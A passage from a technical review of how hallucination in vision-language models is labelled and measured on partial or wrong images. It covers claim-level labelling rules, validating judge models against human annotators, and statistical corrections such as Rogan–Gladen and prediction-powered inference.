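| Same-domain wrong image | 95.5% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| Other-domain wrong image | 98.3% | 32.4% | 31.9% |
| All | 97.9% | 32.2% | 31.6% |

Agreement was lowest for wrong images from the same domain, where a short caption may fit both the right image and the wrong one. The test covered four versions of one model and no valid images. It also compared the judge with itself, so it can't detect mistakes the judge makes with both kinds of input.

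Captions work here because the judge mainly has to check whether the model had the right image. They would not work for a cropped image, because a caption such as "a café receipt" describes the cropped photo and the complete one equally well, so the judge couldn't use it to check whether the total was in view. For a partial input, the judge needs either the image or a description of everything visible, including the text.

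### A judge that counts every addition

Sethuraman and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For each shortened video, it receives a summary of the visible actions, the action that the researchers removed, and the tested model's one-sentence summary. The researchers instruct it to be "maximally strict" and to mark the tested model's summary as hallucinated if it adds an event, completes a partly visible action, infers a cause, intention or outcome, or describes the removed action in any form.

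The strict rule fits this task because the tested models were told to infer nothing, but it is less suitable for ordinary descriptions. If a video shows someone cracking eggs into a hot pan, most people would accept "she is making breakfast", but under the rule this is a hallucination because it infers an intention.

The rule also depends on the reference summary being complete. Suppose a video shows a woman in a blue apron chopping an onion, and the reference mentions only the chopping. If a model mentions the apron, the rule would require the judge to mark its accurate description as hallucinated. This may be one reason people failed 22% of the time, though Sethuraman and colleagues attribute those failures to people describing actions they expected but did not see.

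One extra detail is enough to fail the summary test, but the same researchers used a much more lenient rule to test whether models notice anomalies, such as shuffled frames or a car pasted into the scene. In the anomaly test, GPT-4o-mini gives 1 point for a clear identification, 0.5 for a partial or vague one, and 0 for a miss, and the researchers count 0.5 as correct.

### Degrees of support

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026) uses a separate label for claims that start from the evidence but go further than it allows. The study audited Gemini 2.5 Pro as a search system that cites YouTube videos, and used three judge models to assess whether the cited videos supported 11,943 claims. The judges received each video's transcript, title, description and upload date, but not the video itself.

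The scheme had seven labels for claims. A claim is "supported" if it is a valid summary or inference, and "contradicted" if it conflicts with the evidence. It is "overstated" if it changes "some" to "all" or "might" to "is", and "unverifiable" if it adds a specific detail that the evidence lacks. The other three labels cover understatement, misread sarcasm or tone, and claims about events after the upload date.

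On the cropped receipt, "the whole bill came to 17.00" would be overstated. The visible prices do add up to 17.00, but the missing part may list further charges. "The visible items come to 17.00" is harder to label. The judges are prompted to accept logical consequences, such as "hiking" for a walk in the woods, but to treat missing numbers as unverifiable. The sum is a logical consequence of the visible prices, but it appears nowhere on the receipt.

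Judges also have more to disagree about when the labels are finer. GPT-5.2 labelled 12.2% to 18.7% of claims unsupported, depending on the subject area, and most of those as overstated. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast labelled only 3.7% to 6.5% unsupported, and most of those as unverifiable. According to one video, a disorder affects the thumb nails most often and the other nails less *frequently*, but the search system wrote that it affects the other nails less *severely*. Gemini labelled this claim overstated, GPT-5.2 labelled it unverifiable, and Grok labelled it supported.

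The verdicts also depended on the evidence the judge was given. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello gave Gemini 3 Flash the videos for a sample in which half the claims had previously been labelled supported. It labelled 62.6% of the 997 usable claims supported, a net increase of about 125. Some of the newly supported claims were probably true of something on screen that the transcript didn't mention. Chance may explain part of the increase, because a claim that the judge had rejected by accident would tend to pass a second time. But the increase is much larger than the change Ahmed and colleagues found when they replaced captions with images. Checking a specific detail requires fuller evidence than identifying a wrong image, for which a rough description may be enough.

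For M-HalDetect, an older dataset from 2023, Gunjal and colleagues had people label parts of image descriptions as accurate, inaccurate, analysis or unsure. "Analysis" covered interpretations that the image doesn't directly show. In a description of the receipt, "this was a light lunch for two" would fit that label, so a labeller would not have to call it accurate or inaccurate.

### Splitting a response into claims

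FActScore, a 2023 method for checking generated text, breaks the text into claims that a labeller can check one at a time. This shows how much of a long response is wrong, which a single verdict on the whole response would not.

Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello took their claims from the parts of the search system's answer that the system had linked to particular videos. They left out claims that were shorter than 60 characters or cited more than one video. The judges also received the full answer, but could use it only to work out what words such as "it" referred to. Without this rule, a judge might accept an unsupported sentence because another sentence in the answer repeats it.

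Some of these claims still combine several facts. One is that about 40% of cases of retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, come from an inherited mutation in the RB1 gene. According to the relevant passage of the transcript, about 40% of cases come from a faulty gene, which it doesn't name, and the fault can be inherited or acquired. The percentage is therefore supported, the gene's name is unverifiable from this passage, and the inheritance is overstated. Two judges labelled the whole claim overstated and the third labelled it unverifiable, perhaps because they focused on different parts.

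Splitting can also remove a qualification. "If the café adds ten per cent, the total is 18.70" is a marked inference, but "the total is 18.70" is not. Each claim should keep any condition or hedge that applies to it.

The hallucination rate is then the number of hallucinated claims divided by the total number of claims. The rate also depends on how a study combines responses. Suppose one response contains ten claims, one of them hallucinated, and another contains only one claim, which is hallucinated. Pooling the claims gives 2 of 11, or 18%, while averaging the two responses' rates gives 55%. With pooling, a model can lower its rate by adding claims that are easy to get right.

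### One response under three rules

Suppose a model receives the photo of the café receipt, which shows the date and three priced items but cuts off the service charge and total. It gives this invented five-sentence response:

"The receipt is dated 3 March. Its three items come to 17.00. Below them is a service charge of 1.70. The photo cuts off the total, which is presumably 18.70. The customer probably paid by card."

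The fourth sentence contains two claims, so there are six in all. The three judges were designed to give one verdict per response, and two of them for other kinds of input, so their rules need small changes:

- The text-only judge accepts a mention of a missing part as well as a missing image.
- The image-aware judge reads a transcript of the visible part. It accepts claims about that part and claims that say a detail is missing. It rejects any claim that describes an unseen detail as if it were visible, along with anything else that meets neither condition for acceptance.
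- The reference-based judge receives the date and the three priced items as the visible content, and the service charge and total as the missing content.

| Claim | Text-only | Image-aware | Reference-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| The receipt is dated 3 March. | Hallucinated | Passes | Passes |
| The three items come to 17.00. | Hallucinated | Passes | Hallucinated |
| Below them is a service charge of 1.70. | Hallucinated | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
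| The photo cuts off the total. | Passes | Passes | Hallucinated |
| The total is presumably 18.70. | Passes | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| The customer probably paid by card. | Passes | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| **Hallucination rate** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **3 of 6 (50%)** | **5 of 6 (83%)** |

The text-only and image-aware judges give the same rate but agree on only two of the six claims. The text-only judge rejects the correct date and sum but accepts a guess about the card that the photo doesn't support.

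The image-aware judge rejects the presumed total only because the claim is separate from the words "the photo cuts off the total". If the judge assessed the whole sentence, it would accept the sentence because of that acknowledgement, and the rate would be two sentences out of five, or 40%.

The reference-based judge labels even the accurate remark that the photo is cut off as hallucinated, because the list of visible content doesn't mention the cut-off. Adding "the photo ends below the cake" to the list would fix this and lower the hallucination rate to 67%.

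If each judge gave the whole response a single verdict, the text-only judge would pass it because of "presumably" and "probably". The other two would reject it because of the service charge.

### What changes the rate

Even if labellers agree on what the photo shows, the rate depends on which kinds of claim they count. The next table uses the same response, except that in the last row it also ends with a garbled string of digits, which counts as a seventh claim.

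| What counts as hallucinated | Rate |
|---|---|
| Unsupported details stated as seen, unless they are true of the full receipt | 0 of 6 (0%) |
| All unsupported details stated as seen | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| These details and hedged guesses without evidence | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| All of these and marked inferences | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| All of these and garbled output | 4 of 7 (57%) |

The first two rows differ only in how they treat the service charge. The charge is on the full receipt, so a labeller who checks the response against that receipt would accept it.

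The hedged guess about the card payment and the marked inference about the total are harder to label. Nothing in the photo supports the card payment, but the output presents it only as a guess. The total depends partly on the visible prices and partly on the invented service charge. A separate label for guesses would distinguish both claims from false reports of what the photo shows.

Garbled output contains no claim about the photo. Ahmed and colleagues' judge counts it as a mirage by default, but the people who checked the judge's verdicts had a separate label for it. Leaving the garbled string out of the last row would return the rate to 50%. Counting it in the total but not as a hallucination would give 3 of 7, or 43%.

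If a program can't read the judge's verdict, Ahmed and colleagues keep the response in the total but don't count it as a mirage. Frequent unreadable verdicts would therefore lower the reported mirage rate even if the tested model had not improved.

### What a labelling guide must decide

Researchers who choose among these rules after seeing the results can choose the rate they prefer. Ahmed and colleagues settled their rule on 38 responses before people labelled a larger set. For partial inputs, a guide should answer the following questions in advance:

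- Does the labeller see exactly what reached the model, after any cropping, shrinking or frame sampling? If the labeller gets a description instead, does it include every visible detail that a response might mention, and say where the input ends?
- Does each verdict apply to a response, a sentence or a claim? If it applies to a claim, which hedges and acknowledgements stay attached to it?
- Which inferences count as supported? Adding visible prices needs only arithmetic, while a service charge needs an assumption about the café.
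- Do hedged guesses and marked inferences get their own labels, or do they count as grounded or hallucinated?
- Does an unseen detail count as hallucinated even if the full scene shows that it is true?
- How does the labeller treat a statement that part of the input is missing?
- What happens to garbled or empty responses, and to verdicts that a program can't read? Do they stay in the total?
- Which label applies when a claim fits none of the rules?
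- Does the study pool all claims or average the rates of individual responses?

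## Checking judge models against human labels

A judge model can misapply even a clear labelling guide, so researchers have people label some of the same responses and compare the two sets of labels. This comparison can change a study's conclusions. When Ahmed and colleagues audited the judges used for their results on TIDE, the method that trains models to decline, people found far fewer mirages than either judge did and ranked some of the models differently.

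### How the TIDE audit worked

The researchers had already fixed their rule for what counts as a mirage. They then drew 420 responses to blank and wrong images from five configurations of Qwen2.5-VL-7B: the stock model, grounding without the gate, stage 2 only, both stages, and the reversed order. For each configuration and kind of image, they took seven responses from each of four groups:

- responses that both the text-only and the image-aware judge called mirages;
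- responses that neither judge called a mirage;
- responses that only the text-only judge called a mirage;
- responses that only the image-aware judge called a mirage.

The judges therefore disagreed on half of the sample. One judge must be wrong about each of these responses, which makes them useful for finding errors, but such disagreements are less common in the full set. The researchers corrected for this by weighting each group by its real share. Suppose that both judges flag 350 of the 500 responses to one kind of image, and only the text-only judge flags another 21. With seven labels in each group, a label represents 50 responses in the first group and three in the second. Changing one doubtful label in the first group would therefore move the mirage rate for that kind of image by ten percentage points.

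Two annotators saw the question, every image the model had received, and the response, but not the configuration that had produced it or the judge models' labels. They labelled each response as a mirage, an acknowledgement of the problem, a description of the image shown, or garbled or empty text. A third person settled the 99 disagreements without seeing the first two labels.

The first two annotators had a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 on the simpler question of whether a response was a mirage. Across all four labels, they disagreed on 13 of the 140 responses to blank images, 40 of the 140 to other-domain images and 46 of the 140 to same-domain images. People who can see the image often disagree about how to label a response when the image is the right kind of picture but doesn't show what the question asks about, and cropped photos have the same problem.

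### From counts to kappa

After weighting, people labeled 24.6% of the responses as mirages, and the image-aware judge labeled 39.0%. The judge caught 95.7% of the mirages that people identified (recall 0.957), and people agreed with 60.4% of the mirages it flagged (precision 0.604). These four figures determine the full comparison, shown here for 10,000 responses.

| | People: mirage | People: not a mirage | Total |
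|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge: mirage** | 2,354 | 1,546 | 3,900 |
| **Judge: not a mirage** | 106 | 5,994 | 6,100 |
| **Total** | 2,460 | 7,540 | 10,000 |

The judge and the people agree on 2,354 + 5,994 responses, or 83.5%. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If both assigned their labels at random but kept their own overall rates, they would agree on

0.246 × 0.390 + 0.754 × 0.610 = 0.556

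of the responses. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

κ = (0.835 − 0.556) ÷ (1 − 0.556) = 0.628.

Correcting for chance agreement matters because a judge that never reported a mirage would agree with people on 75.4% of these responses, but its kappa would be zero.

The text-only judge had almost the same recall (0.961), but its precision was only 0.483 and its kappa 0.468. It would raise about 2,500 false alarms in the same 10,000 responses, compared with 1,546 for the image-aware judge. Kappa doesn't show whether a judge's errors are mostly false alarms or misses, so the table is worth publishing along with it. Both judges rarely miss a mirage but flag many responses that human labelers don't, and Ahmed and colleagues accept that their published mirage rates are probably too high.

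Agreement also depended on the type of image. The image-aware judge's kappa was 0.91 for blank images, 0.60 for wrong images from the same domain and 0.37 for wrong images from other domains. A team that validated this judge only on blank images would greatly overestimate its accuracy on wrong images.

The captions are probably not the main cause of these disagreements, because the judge's verdicts barely changed when it received the images instead.

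### How garbled replies change the better judge

Ahmed and colleagues also ran the image-aware judge with GPT-4o-mini in place of GPT-5.5. Which model agreed more closely with the human labels depended on how they counted garbled replies.

| Judge | Kappa if garbled replies are not mirages | Kappa if garbled replies are mirages |
|---|---|---|
| Image-aware, GPT-5.5 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Image-aware, GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.63 |
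| Text-only, GPT-4o-mini | 0.47 | 0.65 |

The researchers had decided in advance to use the first column for the human labels. But the image-aware judge's rule counts a garbled reply as a mirage by default, and GPT-5.5 seems to have followed that rule more closely. If GPT-5.5 flagged every garbled reply, the rise in its kappa from 0.63 to 0.84 implies that about 9% of the responses were garbled and that these accounted for more than half of its false alarms. Much of its apparent error would then come from the judge and the people following different rules, which a shared guide could have prevented.

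### Correcting a rate for the judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, they can be used to correct the hallucination rate it reports. Sensitivity is another name for recall. Specificity is the share of responses without a mirage that the judge correctly passes, which for the image-aware judge is 5,994 ÷ 7,540, or 0.795. If θ is the true mirage rate, the judge should report a rate of

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

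The first part counts the mirages it catches and the second its false alarms. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, a formula from 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for judge models. They also show that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With the error rates above, the judge would overstate any true mirage rate below about 83%, which covers almost any model. It would report 20.5% for a model that never produced a mirage.

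Yet this judge's figure for the model trained with both stages was only 13.9%, so the pooled error rates can't be right for that model. The last column of the next table uses the pooled rates to correct the figure for each configuration. These corrected values are calculated from Ahmed and colleagues' figures, and they don't report them.

| Configuration | Image-aware judge | People (95% interval) | Judge's rate after pooled correction |
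|---|---|---|---|
| Stock model | 44.8% | 39.4% (33.4–46.1%) | 32.3% |
| Grounding without the gate | 69.7% | 34.8% (24.7–43.6%) | 65.4% |
| Reversed order | 51.4% | 22.4% (11.0–33.9%) | 41.1% |
| Stage 2 only | 15.5% | 14.8% (12.0–16.3%) | −6.7% |
| Both stages | 13.9% | 11.8% (8.2–14.3%) | −8.8% |

The corrected rates average 24.6%, the same as the human labels, because the error rates came from these five configurations combined. But the correction is wrong for each configuration, and it gives two of them impossible negative rates. Software that replaced those rates with zero would report that training had eliminated mirages, although people still found them in about 12% to 15% of the responses.

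The judge's specificity, the share of responses passed by people that it also passed, must differ widely between configurations. With both stages, the judge flagged 13.9% of the responses, so its specificity was at least 84% even if every flag was a false alarm. For grounding without the gate, it flagged 34.9 percentage points more of the responses than people did, so its specificity was at most 46%. Using the top of the interval for the human rate raises that limit only to 54%. Garbled replies may explain part of the difference if stage 1 training produces more of them.

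### When a correction makes a comparison worse

The appendix to Ahmed and colleagues' paper shows that the human labels change the ranking of the five configurations, although the main text says they preserve it. People and both judges gave the two lowest rates to the same configurations, the both-stages and stage-2-only ones. Among the other three, the image-aware judge gave the stock model the lowest rate, while people gave it the highest.

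This weakens the finding that training in the reversed order leaves the mirage rate about as high as before. By the human labels, the reversed order reduced the rate from 39.4% to 22.4%, and the two intervals barely overlap. The evidence that grounding alone makes mirages more common is weaker still, since the model trained only on grounding had a slightly lower rate than the stock model by the human labels. The main result holds up, since training with both stages in the original order reduced the mirage rate by 27.6 percentage points according to people and by 30.9 according to the judge.

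After the pooled correction, that reduction becomes 41.1 points, which is further from the human result than the uncorrected figure. The pooled correction uses the same error rates for both models, so their false alarms cancel out and the difference between the models is divided by sensitivity + specificity − 1. That divisor is 0.752 here, so the correction makes every difference about a third larger, even if the judge's actual error rates differ between the models.

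In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) found the same problem with text questions. Two language models answered biology and math questions, and two judges marked the answers. Fiedler measured each judge's quality by sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. One judge's J was similar for the two models' math answers (0.64 and 0.67) but differed widely for their biology answers (0.18 and 0.53). Using one correction for both models could produce a confident estimate that the less accurate model was the more accurate one.

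Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid when the labelled sample and the main set contain different proportions of good and bad responses. A team could therefore measure a judge's error rates on a stock model with many mirages and use them to correct the results for a trained model with few. This works only if the judge's error rates are the same on both models, and in the TIDE audit they were not. To check, a team has to label some responses from each model, so reusing one labelled sample saves much less labor than intended.

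### Prediction-powered inference

Another method, prediction-powered inference, doesn't need the judge's sensitivity or specificity. It measures how far the judge's overall rate is from the human one in a random sample, then subtracts that difference from the judge's rate on the main set. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compare it with Rogan–Gladen. If *p* is the judge's rate on the main set, and *p*ₛ and *h* are the judge's rate and the human rate on the labelled sample, the estimate is

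*p* − (*p*ₛ − *h*).

A refinement called PPI++ lets the judge count for less:

*h* + λ(*p* − *p*ₛ).

Setting λ to 0 ignores the judge, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula. The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones.

In an invented example, a judge flags 600 of a model's 2,000 responses to cropped receipts as hallucinated, or 30%. People and the judge both label another 200 randomly chosen responses from the same model. People find 28 hallucinated, and the judge flags 25 of those. It also flags 34 of the 172 that people call grounded, so it flags 29.5% of this sample in total. The table gives the resulting estimates with approximate 95% intervals.

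| Method | Hallucination rate | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, uncorrected | 30.0% | 28.0–32.0% |
| Human labels alone | 14.0% | 9.2–18.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 14.7% | 6.5–22.9% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 14.5% | 8.6–20.4% |
| PPI++ (λ = 0.37) | 14.2% | 10.0–18.3% |

The uncorrected rate is about twice as high as the others and has the narrowest interval. That interval accounts only for sampling error, not the judge's errors, so labelling more responses with the same judge would narrow the interval without correcting the rate.

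The judge also adds little here. PPI++ is only slightly more precise than the human labels alone, and the other two corrections are less precise. Rogan–Gladen has the widest interval, partly because it divides by a number below 1, which magnifies any error in the numerator. This fits Chen and colleagues' proof that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen with large samples.

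A judge is more useful when its labels agree more closely with human labels. At the pooled error rates from the TIDE audit, and with unlimited responses for the judge to label, using PPI++ to combine 100 random human labels with the judge's labels would give an estimate about as precise as one from 179 human labels alone. Using Rogan–Gladen instead would give an estimate only as precise as one from 79 human labels alone.

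Choosing which responses to label can narrow the Rogan–Gladen interval. In the receipt example, about four fifths of the uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so extra labels on grounded responses help most. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten labels each for grounded and hallucinated responses, then giving more of the remaining labels to the type that adds more uncertainty.

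Prediction-powered inference fails when the labelled sample isn't representative of the main set. In the TIDE audit, the judge's pooled rate was 14.4 points too high. Subtracting 14.4 points from the judge's rate for each configuration would give 55.3% for grounding without the gate, where people found 34.8%, and −0.5% for both stages. Rogan–Gladen can still work when the mix of responses differs, but it fails when the judge's error rates change or when Youden's J is close to zero. Both methods assume the human labels are correct, so neither can determine whether a garbled reply is a mirage.

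### How other studies checked their judges

Validation studies differ in what the judge decided and in how the researchers measured agreement. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G et al., 2026) used GPT-4 to compare answers from eight vision-language models with reference answers. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) gave three judges remote-sensing images, such as aerial views, along with each model's reasoning and answer. *MMPCBench* (Li, Li et al., 2026) tested whether models point out flaws in their inputs, including images missing about 30%, 50% or 80% of the necessary visual information.

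Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello checked the judges in their audit of video search against two annotators, each with a separate set of claims. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) had a judge score generated outputs, such as images and video, against written criteria. Their study shows how much the instructions given to the judge and the human annotators can matter, though it doesn't measure whether claims about an input are grounded.

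| Study | Judge | Items checked | Agreement with people | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and colleagues | GPT-5.5, image-aware | 420 | 83% | kappa 0.63 |
| | GPT-4o-mini, text-only | 420 | 74% | kappa 0.47 |
| Kogilathota and colleagues | GPT-4 | 200 | 97% | not given |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 100 | 95% | kappa 0.89 |
| | Qwen3-max | 100 | 75% | kappa 0.50 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 100 | 67% | kappa 0.32 |
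| Li and colleagues | Panel of three models | 180 | 78% | kappa 0.71 |
| Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello | Gemini 3 Flash | 102 and 101 | 90.2% and 95.0% | not given |
| | GPT-5.2 | 102 and 101 | 82.4% and 94.1% | not given |
| | Grok 4.1 Fast | 102 and 101 | 80.4% and 90.1% | not given |
| Patel and colleagues | One model | 1,499 | 70.8% | Scott's pi 0.41 |

Small samples leave a lot of uncertainty even when agreement is high. GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 95 of 100 remote sensing examples. If *a* is the observed agreement, *n* the number of examples and *z* = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

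[*a* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*).

With *a* = 0.95 and *n* = 100, this gives (0.969 ± 0.047) ÷ 1.038, or about 89% to 98%. The judge could therefore be wrong about anywhere from one response in fifty to one in nine.

The choice of judge made a large difference in that study, even though all three received the same prompt. Liu and colleagues used the majority vote of the three for their main hallucination rates. Qwen3-max had a kappa of 0.86 with the majority but only 0.50 with people, and Gemini 3 Pro had 0.62 and 0.32. Each judge's own vote counts towards the majority, which raises its kappa with the majority. But Qwen3-max still had a kappa of 0.81 with the other two judges in cases where those two agreed. Judges can share errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence that they are right. If Qwen3-max and Gemini make the same mistake, they outvote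 GPT-5.2, which agreed with people far more often.

The same judges also ranked the tested models differently. Gemini 3 Pro labelled 66.6% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's responses and 56.3% of Claude 3.7's as hallucinated, while GPT-5.2 labelled 48.5% and 62.3%. Unless the reversal is due to sampling error, at least one judge's error rates differed between the two models, as in the TIDE audit. A judge that was only stricter would raise both rates without changing their order.

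### What high agreement can hide

GPT-4 agreed with the human labels on 97% of the 200 validation responses in *HALP*, but high agreement is less informative when hallucinations are rare. About one in ten responses in the study was hallucinated. If the validation sample had the same rate, it contained 20 hallucinations. GPT-4's labels differed from the human labels on six responses, so its sensitivity would be 70% if all six were hallucinations it missed, and 100% if none were. The human labels look reliable, since the three annotators had a score of 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers.

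How a study picks its sample can also hide misses. In Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello's samples, Gemini 3 Flash had called about half the claims supported and half unsupported. In the second annotator's sample, Gemini missed none of the 46 claims that the annotator found unsupported, so all 50 claims it had called supported were correct. But with no errors in 50, the true error rate among claims Gemini calls supported could still be about 6%.

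In the full audit, Gemini passed about 95% of the claims. If 6% of those were unsupported, Gemini would have caught only about 45% of all unsupported claims (its sensitivity). This is close to the worst case that the sample allows, not a likely estimate. Ruling it out would take many more human labels on claims that Gemini passed.

*MMPCBench* comes closest to testing judges on partial inputs, but its overall agreement figure doesn't show how reliably the judge panel recognized that a model had noticed a missing part of an image. Agreement of 78% with a kappa of 0.71 implies chance agreement of about 24%, whereas a yes/no label would give at least about 48% at that level of agreement. The figure must therefore include more detailed labels, perhaps the three-point scores for how well a model diagnosed the flaw. The panel's prompts also described the flaw in each input, which made its task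 easier than that of a judge that must find the gap itself.

A large sample makes an agreement estimate more precise, but not higher. With 1,499 judgments, Patel and colleagues' figure of 70.8% has a sampling error of just over two points. Scott's pi resembles Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two labellers' combined rates. The judge followed written criteria that the people never saw, so some disagreements may reflect different standards rather than mistakes. Patel and colleagues attribute the gap partly to that difference, and partly to judge errors and the difficulty of writing criteria for open-ended requests.

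Narrow questions are easier to judge. Zhao and colleagues' judge matched human labels on nearly all of the replaced close-ups, but it only had to classify whether a model's response claimed the target was visible. Checking whether a cropped receipt supports each claim in a response also requires reading the receipt, so high agreement on the close-ups doesn't show that a judge will be accurate on receipts.

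### A protocol for partial inputs

A check on partial inputs needs questions that the visible part can answer as well as ones that it can't. Otherwise, a judge that flagged every response would look highly sensitive, and its false alarms would never show. A team could proceed as follows:

1. Write the labelling guide and try it on a few dozen responses, including garbled ones. Fix the guide before drawing the main sample, and leave the trial responses out of that sample.
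2. Prepare complete, cropped, covered and early-ending versions of the same photos, documents or videos. Ask about visible and missing details in each, and save the exact pixels or frames that reach the model.
3. Sample responses separately for each tested model and each type of input. A random sample is simplest. If labels are scarce, add responses on which two judges disagree, and record each response's chance of selection so that weighting can correct for it.
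4. Have two people label each claim from the saved input, without seeing the model's name or the judge's verdict. Have a third person settle disagreements without seeing the first two labels. Report how often the first two agreed on each type of input.
5. Store the human labels before comparing them with the judge's. Count the responses for which the judge gave no readable verdict.
6. For every combination of model and input type, publish the four counts that compare the judge with people, along with sensitivity, specificity, kappa and their intervals. A judge that is right about 95% of responses to complete photos and 70% of responses to cropped ones is right 90% of the time overall if four fifths of the photos are complete.
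7. Check that the sample contains enough hallucinated responses. In the receipt example, the judge caught 25 of 28, so its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 73% to 96%.
8. Estimate each hallucination rate with PPI++, using human labels from the same model and input type. Share a Rogan–Gladen correction between models only if their measured error rates are close and the intervals are narrow enough to rule out a large difference. Publish the uncorrected rate and the human rate too.
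9. Recalculate the results with other reasonable rules for garbled replies, hedged guesses and marked inferences. If the order of the models changes, report both orders.
10. Repeat the check when the judge, its prompt or the tested model changes.
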